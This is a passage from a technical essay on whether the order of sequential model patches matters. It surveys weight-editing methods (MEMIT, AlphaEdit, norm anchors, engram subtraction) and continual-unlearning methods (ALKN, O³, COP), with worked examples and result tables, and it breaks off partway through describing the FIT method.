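These results give a reason to expect order effects between patches. Once a developer applies the March patch, the June patch acts on a model whose training history includes it. If the June patch is an unlearning step, the amount it removes and the abilities it damages may depend on whether the March patch came first, though how much is unknown. The stages in the experiment used thousands of examples and up to ten passes, so a small patch may have a much weaker effect on later training.

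The growth formula carries over to patches more directly. The proof uses the order of the training stages only to show that the two models start with different weights, and the formula holds for any starting difference. If the patch orders March–June and June–March leave a linear model with different weights, a September patch made by gradient ascent will enlarge the part of that difference that overlaps with its forget set. It will do the same to differences caused by random seeds. In the repeated runs on the small Qwen model, the spread between seeds was narrow for the first few unlearning steps and then widened. An experiment on patch order therefore has to measure the spread between seeds after the last patch, because using an earlier measurement would make an order effect look more convincing than it is.

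The recency effect matters most to a developer who wants to withdraw a patch. If refusals behave as they did in these experiments, the newest refusal patch will be the slowest to remove by gradient ascent. It may not also survive other training the longest, because the unlearning in the experiment targeted the refusals directly, whereas a later patch usually targets something else and weakens an earlier one by accident.

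These results cover only what Yu and colleagues call local methods, which use only gradients from the forget set. They argue that when a model was trained in stages, a local unlearning method that ignores the order of those stages can't always match a retrained model. Non-local methods also use the retained data, as NegGrad+ does. The extreme case is retraining from scratch, which gives a standard that doesn't depend on the order of requests. Yu and colleagues warn that non-local methods typically need more retained data when what the model has to keep is more varied.

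## Can weight edits be computed so that order does not matter?

Patches made by training depend on order because each one starts from the weights that the last one left. A developer who edits weights directly calculates each change with a formula, and can choose which model's numbers to use in it. If the developer calculates every edit from the original model, the edits can be added together in any order with the same result. Order matters again if each edit is calculated from the model that earlier edits have changed.

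### A layer as a lookup table

Locate-then-edit methods treat part of a language model as a table of facts. Inside each layer, one set of weights turns the layer's input into a list of numbers, the key. Another set, the matrix W, multiplies the key to give a second list, the value, which influences the words the model goes on to choose:

v = Wk

Researchers first locate the layers that most affect the model's factual answers, and then change W in those layers, usually early ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe the standard procedure. To change the model's answer about who is president of the United States, the developer takes four steps:

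1. Run the prompt "The president of the United States is" and record the key at the last word of the subject, "States".
2. Search by gradient descent for a value v that would make the model give the new answer. This search leaves the weights alone.
3. Subtract the value that the layer produces now. The difference, r = v − Wk, is called the residual.
4. Solve for a change to W that produces the new value for this key and disturbs the values for other keys as little as possible.

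The last step is a least-squares problem, so it can be solved exactly without training. The ROME method solves it for one fact at a time, and MEMIT for thousands together. AlphaEdit, which Slocum and colleagues tested, limits the weight change to directions that hardly affect the knowledge the edit is meant to preserve.

Most of these methods take their key from a named subject, so they suit an edit about Ana's address better than a general refusal to write phishing emails, which has no single subject.

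### Two edits with overlapping keys

If two keys overlap, any change to W that affects the value for one usually affects the value for the other. This is because W does not store facts in separate rows, as a real table does, where one entry can be changed without affecting the others.

Suppose a layer has one output, which starts at 0 for every key. An output of 1 makes the model say that a person's address is private, and the developer wants that output for both Ana and Ben. Ana's key is (1, 0) and Ben's is (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, and their overlap is 0.6. The smallest change that corrects the output for one key adds the remaining error times that key to the weights.

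If the developer edits Ana first, the weights become (1, 0). Ben's output is now 0.6, so his edit adds only 0.4 times his key. That changes the weights to (1.24, 0.32) and brings Ben's output to 1, but it also raises Ana's to 1.24. In the reverse order, Ana's output ends at 1 and Ben's at 1.24.

| How the developer edits | Final weights | Ana's output | Ben's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, then Ben | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.24 | 1 |
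| Ben, then Ana | (1, 0.8) | 1 | 1.24 |
| Both edits computed on the original weights, then added | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| One joint edit | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |

If the keys overlap by c, the earlier edit ends up off by c(1 − c). The error is zero when the keys don't overlap, and also when they are identical, because the later edit then changes nothing.

The edits in the third row of the table are added together, so their order does not matter, but both outputs are wrong by 0.6. Making the edits commute is therefore easy, but it is difficult to do so and still hit both targets, as the joint edit does.

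### Carrying the sums from one edit to the next

A joint edit normally requires all the edits to be available at once. Liu, Liu and colleagues show how to get the same result when they arrive one at a time. They start from the objective that MEMIT minimizes for a whole batch:

λ₁ Σ‖(W₀ + Δ)kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ₂‖ΔK₀‖²

Here W₀ is the original matrix and Δ is the total change to it. The sum runs over all the edits, and K₀ holds a large sample of keys whose values should stay as they are. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the new facts count against the old ones. The solution is

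Δ = BA⁻¹, with A = λ₁ Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ and B = λ₁ Σ rᵢkᵢᵀ

B is the sum of the requested corrections, and A measures how much the keys overlap with one another and with the preserved keys. Each edit adds one term to A and one to B. Because the order in which terms are added doesn't change a sum, the order of the edits doesn't change Δ.

In the example, with λ₁ = 1 and no preserved keys, B is (1.6, 0.8), the weights the developer got by adding the two separate edits. Multiplying by A⁻¹ corrects for the overlap and gives (1, 0.5).

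The theorem by Liu, Liu and colleagues turns this into a rule for one new edit at a time. If Δ is the change so far, and k and r belong to the new edit, the developer first adds the new key's term to A and then computes

Δ_new = Δ + λ₁(r − Δk)kᵀA⁻¹

The bracket is the part of the correction that earlier edits haven't made. The factor kᵀA⁻¹ directs the change away from keys that the developer has already edited. After Ana's edit, the weights are (1, 0) and Ben's remaining correction is 0.4. The rule adds 0.4 × (0, 1.25) = (0, 0.5), which doesn't change Ana's output. In the reverse order, the rule starts from (0.6, 0.8) and adds 0.4 × (1, −0.75) = (0.4, −0.3). Both orders end at (1, 0.5).

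At every step, the rule produces the same model that a batch edit of the same facts would. In exact arithmetic, the model therefore depends only on which edits it has received. The developer also doesn't need to store the old keys, because A and B stay the same size however many edits they contain.

The same algebra suggests that a developer who has kept an edit's key and residual can withdraw that edit by subtracting its terms from A and B. This gives the weights that the remaining edits would have produced on their own. Restoring the original weights and replaying every other edit would give the same result more slowly.

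As with belief merging, order independence is a disadvantage when the developer wants a later edit to replace an earlier one. Suppose one edit sets the target output for Ana to 1 and a later edit sets it to 0. With no preserved keys, least squares gives 0.5 in either order. To get 0, the developer has to remove the old edit from the sums before adding the new one.

### Why ordinary sequential editing drifts

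Liu, Liu and colleagues compare their rule with two common ways of editing in sequence. History-agnostic methods apply each edit as if it were the first, so A contains only the preserved keys and the newest one. History-regularized methods, such as the usual sequential form of AlphaEdit, also include the keys of earlier edits in A.

Including those keys protects the earlier edits but doesn't remove the order effect. When such a method makes its tenth edit, A contains ten keys, and by the thousandth it contains a thousand. The method never recomputes the tenth edit with the larger A. An edit therefore tends to have a bigger effect if it comes early.

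A model with one weight shows how far the methods can diverge. Suppose every edit has a key of 1 and a residual of the same size r, and the preserved keys contribute 1 to A. After t edits, the weight has moved by

- rt/2 under the history-agnostic method
- r(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(t + 1)) under the history-regularized method
- rt/(t + 1) under the batch-equivalent rule

After 10,000 edits, these come to 5,000r, about 8.8r and just under r. Liu, Liu and colleagues prove a general bound on the size of the weight matrix that follows the same pattern. The bound grows in proportion to the number of edits for history-agnostic methods, grows with the logarithm of that number for history-regularized methods, and stays constant for the batch-equivalent rule. The proof assumes that keys and residuals stay below a fixed size. This assumption fails in a model close to collapse, where the weights can grow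 much faster.

### Ten thousand edits in a row

To test the rule, Liu, Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits, one at a time, in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The edits came from CounterFact and ZsRE, two standard collections of factual edits. History-agnostic editors typically failed within a few hundred edits. History-regularized editors lasted for thousands, and the batch-equivalent versions still worked after all 10,000.

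The next table gives results for the batch-equivalent form of MEMIT on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The success rate is the percentage of edits for which the model ranks the new answer first, and the paraphrase rate is the same percentage for reworded prompts. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 1,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
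|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98.8 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 90.9 |
| Paraphrase rate | 54.4 | 49.0 | 89.1 | 84.5 |
| MMLU accuracy | 72.5 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 70.5 |

Some edits still fail. A batch edit with all 10,000 CounterFact facts also reaches 91.3 percent, so the order of the edits can't explain the failures. With so many facts in the same few matrices, least squares can't fit them all exactly. The rule guarantees that edits commute, but not that every edit succeeds. About half of the CounterFact paraphrases also fail from early on, so many of these edits would not meet a strict version of the Success postulate.

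The evidence on order comes from the proof and from the match with batch editing, which has no order to begin with. That match depends on how the developer carries out the arithmetic. Liu, Liu and colleagues tried three versions of the same rule using ordinary 32-bit numbers:

| Version | CounterFact success, 2,000 edits | CounterFact success, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Batch editing | 97.6 | 91.3 |
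| Update both A⁻¹ and the weights from their previous values | 95.3 | 81.2 |
| Recompute A⁻¹, but update the weights from their previous values | 96.9 | 88.2 |
| Keep A and B, and recompute the weights from W₀ | 97.6 | 91.3 |

Updating from previous values carries every rounding error into the next step. By 10,000 edits, these errors lower the fastest version's score by ten percentage points. Rounding errors also depend on the sequence of calculations, so two orders would probably give somewhat different weights even though they are algebraically equal. Recomputing from W₀ avoids most of this, but the developer has to invert a large matrix at every edit. The older methods also do this, and Liu, Liu and colleagues report that it takes them about three seconds per edit across five layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

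### Where the guarantee stops

The proof requires every key and residual to stay fixed, which the developer can ensure by always measuring them on the original model. This is enough if only one layer is edited. If several are edited, each layer must also have its own objective that ignores changes in the others, which is how Liu, Liu and colleagues set up their main experiments.

MEMIT's procedure for editing several layers doesn't meet this condition. It edits an early layer, which changes the keys that reach the next layer, and then edits that layer using the changed keys. When edits are made one after another, the sums for later layers therefore mix keys from differently edited models, and these are not the keys a batch edit would have used.

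Liu, Liu and colleagues measured what happens when they apply their rule to this procedure anyway. They tried computing each edit's target value on the original model and on the latest edited one. After 10,000 edits, the success rates were:

| | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Batch editing | 92.1 | 91.3 |
| Targets from the original model | 89.7 | 88.8 |
| Targets from the latest model | 93.8 | 98.3 |

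Targets computed from the latest model work better, even better than the batch edit, because they reflect the effects of earlier edits. This also makes them depend on which edits came earlier, so a developer using this procedure may have to choose between a higher success rate and a guarantee that order does not matter.

### What happens when the edits are reordered

A direct test of order comes from Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, a different group. They studied why sequential editing collapses and traced it to a feedback loop. Under the simplest editing rule, each edit changes the squared size of the weight matrix by

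(‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

In the example with Ana and Ben, the squared size is 1 after Ana's edit, and Ben's edit adds 1² − 0.6² = 0.64. In real models, larger weights make the search in step 2 produce larger target values, which make the weights larger again. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that the matrix grows roughly exponentially.

Their remedy, the norm anchor, rescales every target value to a fixed length before the edit. They set this length by making trial edits to 1,000 facts on the original model. After AlphaEdit made all 20,877 CounterFact edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.0 percent of cases with the anchor and 66.3 percent without it.

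A fixed length might work badly if easy and hard edits arrive in separate phases. To test this, Liu, Zhu and colleagues ranked the first 4,000 CounterFact edits by how large a change each would need on the original model. They ran the edits in three orders: the dataset's own, easiest to hardest, and hardest to easiest. The score combines success on the edited prompts, success on paraphrases, and lack of damage to related facts.

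| Editor | Edits made | Dataset order | Easiest first | Hardest first | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1,500 | 81.76 | 82.77 | 54.70 | 28.07 |
| AlphaEdit with anchor | 1,500 | 86.25 | 84.91 | 87.68 | 2.77 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | 52.85 | 50.32 | 50.76 | 2.53 |
| AlphaEdit with anchor | 4,000 | 83.44 | 82.01 | 83.76 | 1.75 |
| MEMIT | 300 | 85.87 | 84.88 | 51.52 | 34.35 |
| MEMIT with anchor | 300 | 90.56 | 90.76 | 90.94 | 0.38 |
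| MEMIT | 1,000 | 50.57 | 50.54 | 50.37 | 0.20 |
| MEMIT with anchor | 1,000 | 80.32 | 78.98 | 68.59 | 11.73 |

Liu, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the anchor makes editing much less sensitive to order. The drop in spread is very large at 1,500 edits for AlphaEdit and 300 for MEMIT, but at those points the three models have not received the same edits. After 1,500 of the 4,000 edits, one model has received the easiest 1,500 and another the hardest, so the spread combines an effect of order with a difference in which edits each model has received.

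The three AlphaEdit models have all received the same edits only once they reach 4,000. With the anchor, their scores at that point differ by 1.75 points. For comparison, setting the anchor from unusually low or high trial values moved the score by up to 0.90 points, so the remaining effect of order on this score is small. Each order has only one score, so it is unclear how much of the difference would recur in a repeated test.

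A small difference between two orders is good news only if both models still work. Without the anchor, AlphaEdit's spread at 4,000 edits is only 2.53 points, but all three models have collapsed. The score is based on comparisons between two answers, so a model that guesses gets about 50. The order affected how soon AlphaEdit failed but did not prevent the failure. At 1,000 edits, MEMIT's spread is 0.20 without the anchor and 11.73 with it, because the models without it have already collapsed.

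The anchor also doesn't make edits commute. Ana's and Ben's target values both already have length 1, so an anchor of that length would change nothing, and whichever was edited first would still end at 1.24. Each anchored edit still takes the old value from the latest weights. The anchor does remove the feedback that turns small early differences into large later ones. Two models with the same overall score may still not know the same facts, since each could have lost a different set.

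### Memory traces that add up

Another line of work starts from removal. In neuroscience, an engram is the physical trace of a memory. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, define a counterpart in a network's weights, which a developer can subtract to make the model forget a concept. The developer runs texts about the concept through the model and records each layer's inputs. Multiplying each input x by its own transpose and adding up the results gives a matrix for the concept, Σᵢ = Σ xxᵀ. The engram of concept i in a layer with weights W is then

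Eᵢ = WΣᵢ(Σ₁ + … + Σₙ)⁻¹

where the sum in brackets covers all n concepts, including those to keep. To forget some of them, the developer subtracts their engrams from W, each multiplied by a strength α. From ten engrams, a developer can build 1,023 different combinations without any training.

This is closely related to the joint edit. At full strength (α = 1), subtracting the engrams of several concepts solves a least-squares problem that sets the layer's output to zero for those concepts and preserves it for the others. Like A, the bracketed sum corrects for overlap, so the engrams don't overshoot as Ana's and Ben's separate edits did when the developer added them.

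Kwon and colleagues removed classes from image models that had up to 1,000 classes, and a tenth of a set of invented facts from a 1-billion-parameter Llama. On the Llama, the method suppressed word-for-word recall more strongly than eight training-based methods, using about a thirtieth of the computation. The best of those methods still did better overall, mainly because they left fewer signs that the model had ever seen the data.

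In an appendix, Kwon and colleagues propose the compositional memory states hypothesis, which is that a model that acquires or loses two concepts reaches "a consistent equilibrium regardless of the learning sequence". If the engrams are extracted once from the original model, the order of subtraction can't matter, and no experiment is needed to show it. Whether the hypothesis also holds when the model changes between extractions is an empirical question.

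There is a reason to doubt it. Write Pᵢ for Σᵢ(Σ₁ + … + Σₙ)⁻¹, so that removing concept i turns W into W(I − αPᵢ), where I is the identity matrix. If the developer removes concept 1 and then extracts concept 2 from the edited weights, the result is

W(I − αP₁)(I − αP₂) = W(I − αP₁ − αP₂ + α²P₁P₂)

The reverse order ends with α²P₂P₁ instead, so the two results differ by α²W(P₁P₂ − P₂P₁), much as two gradient steps differ by a term in η². This term need not be small, since Kwon and colleagues used a strength of 0.6 in one version of their language-model test, which makes α² 0.36. The calculation also assumes that the layer's inputs stay the same, but edits to earlier layers change the inputs to deeper ones.

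### Six facts, cut in different orders

In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) tested the hypothesis using Kwon and colleagues' released code and their strength of 0.6. Schessl ran the test on six facts in three chat or base models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion parameters. Two facts concerned Paris landmarks, the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. The other four placed the Colosseum in Rome, placed the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin, linked insulin to the pancreas, and named Guido van Rossum as the creator of Python. Each fact had four sentences for extracting its engram and a separate one for testing it. Schessl wrote down the predictions before measuring anything and would have counted a null result as support for the hypothesis.

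In the main comparison, Schessl removed the engrams for the Eiffel Tower, the Colosseum and insulin, in that order, from two copies of each model. For one copy, Schessl extracted all three engrams once, from the original model. For the other, Schessl extracted each engram from the current edited model just before removing it, as a developer might do when deletion requests arrive over time. In a separate comparison, with fresh extraction throughout, Schessl swapped the order of two removals for a closely related pair, the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, and for an unrelated pair, the Eiffel Tower and Python. The table gives the distance between the resulting weights as a share of the size of the edit.

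| Model | Extracted once or afresh | Eiffel and Louvre swapped | Eiffel and Python swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2, 0.5B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

In every model, order mattered more for the related pair, as their overlap would suggest. But even the unrelated pair was far from commuting. In Qwen3, swapping the order of the Paris landmark edits changed the weights about as much as the edit itself had.

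Models with different weights can still give the same answers, so Schessl also measured the loss on each fact's correct answer. Order had the clearest effect on a fact that neither removal targeted, that the Colosseum is in Rome. After Schessl removed facts about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre from Qwen3, the loss on the Colosseum fact was 0.85 nats (units of negative log probability) in one order and 6.50 in the other. These losses correspond to average probabilities of about 43 percent and 0.15 percent for each token of the correct answer.

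As with the library's address, a developer who tested only the two landmarks would miss the difference.

### Erased facts that partly return

Schessl also tracked the Eiffel Tower fact after removing it, while removing other facts. In Qwen2, the loss on the right answer rose from 0.05 nats before any editing to 8.91 after Schessl removed the fact. It then fell to 5.21 after the removal of the Colosseum fact and to 4.85 after the insulin fact. In Qwen3, it fell from 13.20 to 9.88 when Schessl removed the insulin fact, though it had risen before that. In TinyLlama, it hardly moved, but that model had barely learned the fact before editing.

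For an ideal reasoner, removing one fact can't bring back another that was removed earlier, because under Inclusion, a removal can't add anything. Schessl concludes that when deletion is legally required, a developer who has verified that a fact is gone must check again after every later edit.

The return was only partial in Qwen2, where the average probability of each correct token rose 58-fold, from about 0.01 percent to 0.8 percent, but had been 95 percent before the removal. A user who asked the model once would almost certainly still not get the answer, though someone who could ask thousands of times or inspect the probabilities might.

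It is also uncertain whether Qwen2 recovered knowledge. By Schessl's measure, the edits moved its weights by 81 percent of their original size, compared with 31 to 34 percent in the other models. Damage on that scale can shift the probabilities of many words at once, and Schessl tracked only the right answer. Also tracking a wrong answer, such as Rome for the location of the Eiffel Tower, would help distinguish a recovered memory from a general shift.

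### How much of the hypothesis survives?

Schessl regards the hypothesis as falsified for sequential editing but does not dispute the results on single edits. Schessl acknowledges that the tests cover only three small models, one set of six facts, one sequence of removals and two swapped pairs. They also use a single editing strength, and the order term should shrink at lower strengths. Schessl could not access the model in which Kwon and colleagues tested language unlearning, and a larger model ran out of memory.

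The experiment has no repeated runs, but its procedure involves no random choices, so differences between seeds can't explain the results. Rewriting the four sentences about each fact and extracting the engrams again would give a more informative baseline. If new wordings also changed the Colosseum's loss by several nats, order would be only one of many small choices with large effects.

Kwon and colleagues partly anticipated the problem. Their stated limitations restrict the method to fully trained models and rule out using it when removals arrive in a stream. On that reading, Schessl tested a procedure they never recommended. But their hypothesis is broader than the method. It covers the states a model reaches by learning and forgetting in any sequence, and Schessl's results count against it. Schessl's experiments don't test the part about learning, since every edit was a removal. The narrower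 claim, that engrams from one original model combine in any order, still holds because it follows from arithmetic.

### The price of a fixed reference model

Batch-equivalent editing and engram subtraction both avoid order effects because they define every edit relative to one fixed model and combine the edits in a way that does not depend on their order. Chandler and Booth's parallel contraction has the same structure, since it computes each removal from the same initial beliefs.

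The disadvantage is that the reference describes an outdated model. Schessl found that in all three models, each removal moved the layer inputs for untouched facts further from their original values, and Kwon and colleagues' formula depends on those inputs. But fresh measurements aren't always better. In Qwen3, removing three other facts raised the loss on the Louvre fact to 6.93 nats with fresh extraction, but only to 2.82 with the original engrams. In the MEMIT experiment, by contrast, targets from the latest model gave the higher success rate.

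A fixed reference also works only for changes computed with the formula. Suppose a developer edits Ana's address in March, fine-tunes the model on phishing refusals in June, and edits Ben's address in July. Recomputing the edited layers from the original weights in July would discard the June changes to those layers. Measuring Ben's edit on the fine-tuned model would keep the June changes, but the March sums would then have been measured on a different model from Ben's edit.

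The developer can instead make the fine-tuned model the new reference and measure both edits again. The order of Ana's and Ben's edits then no longer matters, but the result of the June training still depends on the March edit coming first. To measure Ana's edit again, the developer must have kept its prompt, which contains the name of the person whose address the edit was meant to protect.

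## Do earlier removals survive later ones in continual unlearning?

In continual unlearning, a developer removes one forget set after another from the same model, usually without keeping the earlier sets. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* that privacy and copyright rules may require the developer to delete its copy of the data once the removal is done.

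*FIT to Forget* cites an early finding from work on copyright that unlearning methods designed for a single request quickly damage a model when used for several requests in a row. The finding comes from MUSE, a 2024 test set of news articles and books.

### What to measure after each request

After each unlearning request, a developer needs to know whether the model has forgotten the new target, whether the old targets are still forgotten, and how much general ability the model has lost. Only the check on old targets measures whether earlier removals have survived.

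Three benchmarks are common. TOFU tests how well a model forgets some of 200 invented authors it learned about only through fine-tuning. RWKU tests how well it forgets real, well-known people it learned about in its original training. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge with 3,668 expert-written multiple-choice questions.

Many studies score forgetting with ROUGE, which measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a score of about 0.35 on TOFU as sufficient forgetting. Utility, the usual name for general ability, is the model's average score on questions it should still answer.

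Whether earlier removals last is what studies report least clearly. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) averages the forgetting score over all requests so far. In one run, this average rose from 0.36 to 0.38 at the fourth request. The average can't show whether some old facts came back or the model forgot the new ones less well. A score of about 0.44 on the new request alone would be enough to explain the rise. Wuerkaixi and colleagues' main results score each request separately, but apparently only right after its removal, so they don't show whether the removal lasted.

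### How one removal can spoil the next

Wuerkaixi and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a series of removals damages a model. In accumulative decline, each removal reduces the model's general ability somewhat, and the losses add up. In cascading degradation, a removal also weakens the model's memory of data that nobody has yet asked to have removed. Suppose a blogging site has trained a model on its users' posts, and Ana closes her account. Ben's posts resemble hers, so removing hers makes the model partly forget his. If Ben then leaves too, the developer applies a full-strength removal to data the model has already partly forgotten, which removes too much.

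Their Proposition 2.1 proves a version of this for a simple classifier, which gives an input x the label 1 with probability σ(x · θ), where θ stands for the weights and σ turns any score into a probability. The classifier unlearns dataset D^f and then dataset D^s by gradient ascent. Each dataset has n examples, and example i in one corresponds to example i in the other. The proposition assumes that corresponding examples have the same label and that their inputs overlap more than the others do:

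max |x_j^f · x_i^s| < k (x_i^f · x_i^s) for j ≠ i

where k is a positive constant. The proof also needs the overlaps between non-corresponding examples to be so small that together they cancel at most half the effect of the corresponding one. Under these assumptions,

‖Δθ_after‖ > ‖Δθ_alone‖ + TC√n

Here Δθ_after is the change in the weights from unlearning D^s after D^f, and Δθ_alone is the change from unlearning D^s on the original model. T is the number of steps in both cases, and C is a positive constant that depends on the data. The norm measures how far the change moves the model's scores on D^s.

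The cause is the size of the ascent steps. The gradient for each example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If an earlier removal has lowered p from 0.9 to 0.5, this factor rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the example's ascent step is five times as large.

The reasoning behind the proposition suggests that old knowledge will stay removed, because ascent on D^s also lowers the model's scores on the corresponding examples in D^f. In this setting, the earlier removal survives but the model's performance elsewhere suffers. The fixed number of steps also matters, since a developer who stopped as soon as the model had forgotten the target would need fewer steps if the target was already half-forgotten.

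Wuerkaixi and colleagues looked for the effect in language models by removing five groups of four TOFU authors in turn, using NPO together with training on retained data. Before each group was removed, the model already gave that group's answers a much lower probability than at the start. They then compared this continual unlearning with independent and joint unlearning, adjusting the learning rates so that the models forgot roughly equally well. Independent unlearning removed each group from a fresh copy of the original model. Their graphs show that continual unlearning reduced utility more per group than independent unlearning did, and that the gap widened. Joint unlearning removed all the groups so far in one step, and utility fell only mildly.

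In their main continual unlearning results, on the small Phi-1.5 model, later removals generally reduced utility more than earlier ones. Utility started at 0.524 and fell to 0.482, 0.447, 0.381, 0.309 and finally 0.184. The last removal reduced it about three times as much as the first, even though they halved the learning rate after each removal.

These losses alone don't prove that overlap between requests caused them, because a damaged model might be more fragile regardless of what it unlearns next. Wuerkaixi and colleagues provide better evidence with a sequence that alternated between news articles and Harry Potter books. Moving from news to a book did less damage than moving from one book to another.

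Their remedy, ALKN, trains a copy of the model to learn the target better and then subtracts that change from the model's weights. It trains less on examples the model has already partly forgotten. It also steers each request toward weights that earlier requests didn't use, and lowers the learning rate on those they did. After the five removals, Phi-1.5 had a utility of 0.453 with ALKN and 0.184 with NPO, and it had forgotten the last group about equally well with either method.

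### One adapter and a detector

Gao and colleagues leave the original weights unchanged. Their method, O³, takes four steps:

1. Train a LoRA adapter to answer questions about the target with a refusal or a random label.
2. For the next request, continue training the same adapter, but add a penalty, λ‖A_{t−1}ᵀA_t‖², that pushes it toward directions it did not use before. A is one of the adapter's two matrices, and t counts the requests.
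3. For each request, train a detector to recognize text that resembles its forget set.
4. When a user asks a question, apply the adapter at a strength set by whichever detector finds the closest match.

The penalty is meant to stop requests from interfering with each other, but it doesn't guarantee that earlier removals survive. Everything the adapter adds to a layer's output is a combination of the columns of A. If the penalty reached zero, the new columns would be perpendicular to the old ones, and the adapter could no longer make any of its earlier corrections. In practice λ is only 0.1, so the penalty has a mild effect, and an adapter that learns to refuse questions on one topic may keep refusing them on another.

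In Gao and colleagues' own tests on TOFU, accuracy on the current request's questions fell from 85–87 percent to 12–16 percent, while utility hardly changed. The detectors are a weak point because the original weights still contain the information. If they fail to recognize a question, the model answers it as if nothing had been removed. Other systems have no adapter and refuse questions that resemble a stored request.

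### Keeping new updates away from old directions

Belieni and colleagues try to protect old removals by restricting how later ones can change the weights. In a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W, a weight change ΔW has no effect on the response to x if ΔWx = 0. Their method, Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), enforces this for inputs from earlier requests:

1. After each removal, run the forget set through the model and record the inputs to every layer.
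2. Find the directions that account for most of these inputs, and add them to a stored matrix V. In the main experiments, each request adds at most 256 directions per layer.
3. For the next request, compute the usual gradient G and remove the part that lies along the stored directions, which leaves G(I − VVᵀ).
4. Update the weights with what remains.

If V covers all the old inputs, a new update leaves the old forget loss unchanged to first order, so for a small step of size η, any change is of order η² or smaller. Belieni and colleagues also prove a stronger result for the case where the developer trains only projected linear layers. If every weight change actually made obeys the projection, and V covers every layer's input for some old example, then the model's output for that example never changes again, whatever the step size. This holds because the first layer receives the same input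 as before and gives the same output, so the next layer also receives the same input, and so on through the network.

The paper's experiments meet these conditions only approximately. V leaves out some directions, the optimizer rescales each step after the projection, and some of the trained weights are not projected. The theorem also covers only the exact examples in the forget set, so a paraphrase of one may elicit the removed behavior again. Anything the first removal missed is also preserved.

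The method needs little memory: for a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, storing 256 directions takes an eighth of the space of storing one gradient. But each request leaves fewer directions for later ones. Belieni and colleagues tested five requests. At 256 directions per request, eight could use up all 2,048, and the layer could then not change at all.

The table gives results after the fifth request for a 1-billion-parameter Llama on TOFU and a 3-billion-parameter Llama on RWKU. The ROUGE scores cover all five requests, and lower scores mean more forgetting.

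| Method | TOFU, ROUGE | TOFU, utility | RWKU, ROUGE | RWKU, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.83 | 0.599 | 0.72 | 0.497 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.17 | 0.159 | 0.02 | 0.366 |
| Gradient ascent with COP | 0.34 | 0.461 | 0.15 | 0.485 |
| NPO | 0.32 | 0.496 | 0.12 | 0.603 |
| NPO with COP | 0.30 | 0.532 | 0.04 | 0.605 |
| Training on refusals | 0.02 | 0.037 | 0.03 | 0.559 |
| Training on refusals with COP | 0.10 | 0.465 | 0.04 | 0.569 |
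| ALKN | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.32 | 0.156 |
| O³ | 0.30 | 0.576 | 0.03 | 0.062 |

COP kept utility from collapsing on TOFU, where gradient ascent and refusal training had severely degraded the model. Its effect on RWKU was smaller, and with a single seed, a difference as small as 0.603 versus 0.605 is not meaningful. Utility on RWKU can exceed its starting value because the methods train on some of the questions used to measure it.

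ALKN did far worse in Belieni and colleagues' tests than in its designers' tests, even though Belieni's team tried 12 settings. O³ kept its utility on TOFU but lost most of it on RWKU, where the team had reused the detector settings from TOFU. Researchers have every reason to tune their own method carefully, so rankings that include it deserve some suspicion.

In all of these runs, with or without COP, the average ROUGE score was no higher after the fifth request than after the first. Some of the fall on TOFU came from later requests that started with lower scores. Even so, removed knowledge did not return on a large scale. The usual failure was damage to everything else, as Proposition 2.1 would suggest.

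### Protected removals can still depend on order

COP limits how a later update can affect an earlier removal, but their order can still matter, and COP can even make it matter more. In the example of Ana and Ben, the layer has keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), weights that start at zero, and a target output of 1 for both keys. Suppose the developer makes each edit with one gradient step of size 0.1 on half the squared error.

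| | Weights, Ana then Ben | Weights, Ben then Ana | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps | (0.156, 0.075) | (0.154, 0.080) | 0.005 |
| Later step projected | (0.100, 0.075) | (0.120, 0.035) | 0.045 |

With projection, the later step leaves the earlier person's output at exactly 0.1 in both orders, so preservation is perfect. But the two results are about eight times as far apart as they were with ordinary steps. The edit that comes first can use any direction, while the later one loses whatever part of its step lies along the other's key. To leading order, the difference between the results is

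(A then B) − (B then A) ≈ η(P_A g_B − P_B g_A)

where g_A and g_B are the gradients at the start, and P_A and P_B project onto the inputs of each request. The order effect of ordinary steps shrinks with η², but this one shrinks only with η.

In this small example, the difference disappears if the developer trains each edit until it reaches its target. Both orders then end at (1, 0.5), the same weights as the joint edit. But gradient ascent has no such target, and Belieni and colleagues stopped after about 20 steps per request on TOFU. In a real network, the guarantee also doesn't cover inputs outside the old forget sets, so the two orders can still have different side effects.

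### Three hundred requests

*FIT to Forget* tests much longer sequences. Its method, FIT, handles each request in three steps:

1. Divide the text into chunks and compare each with earlier requests. If a chunk is very similar to something already removed, and leaving it out hardly changes the model's loss on the request, skip it.
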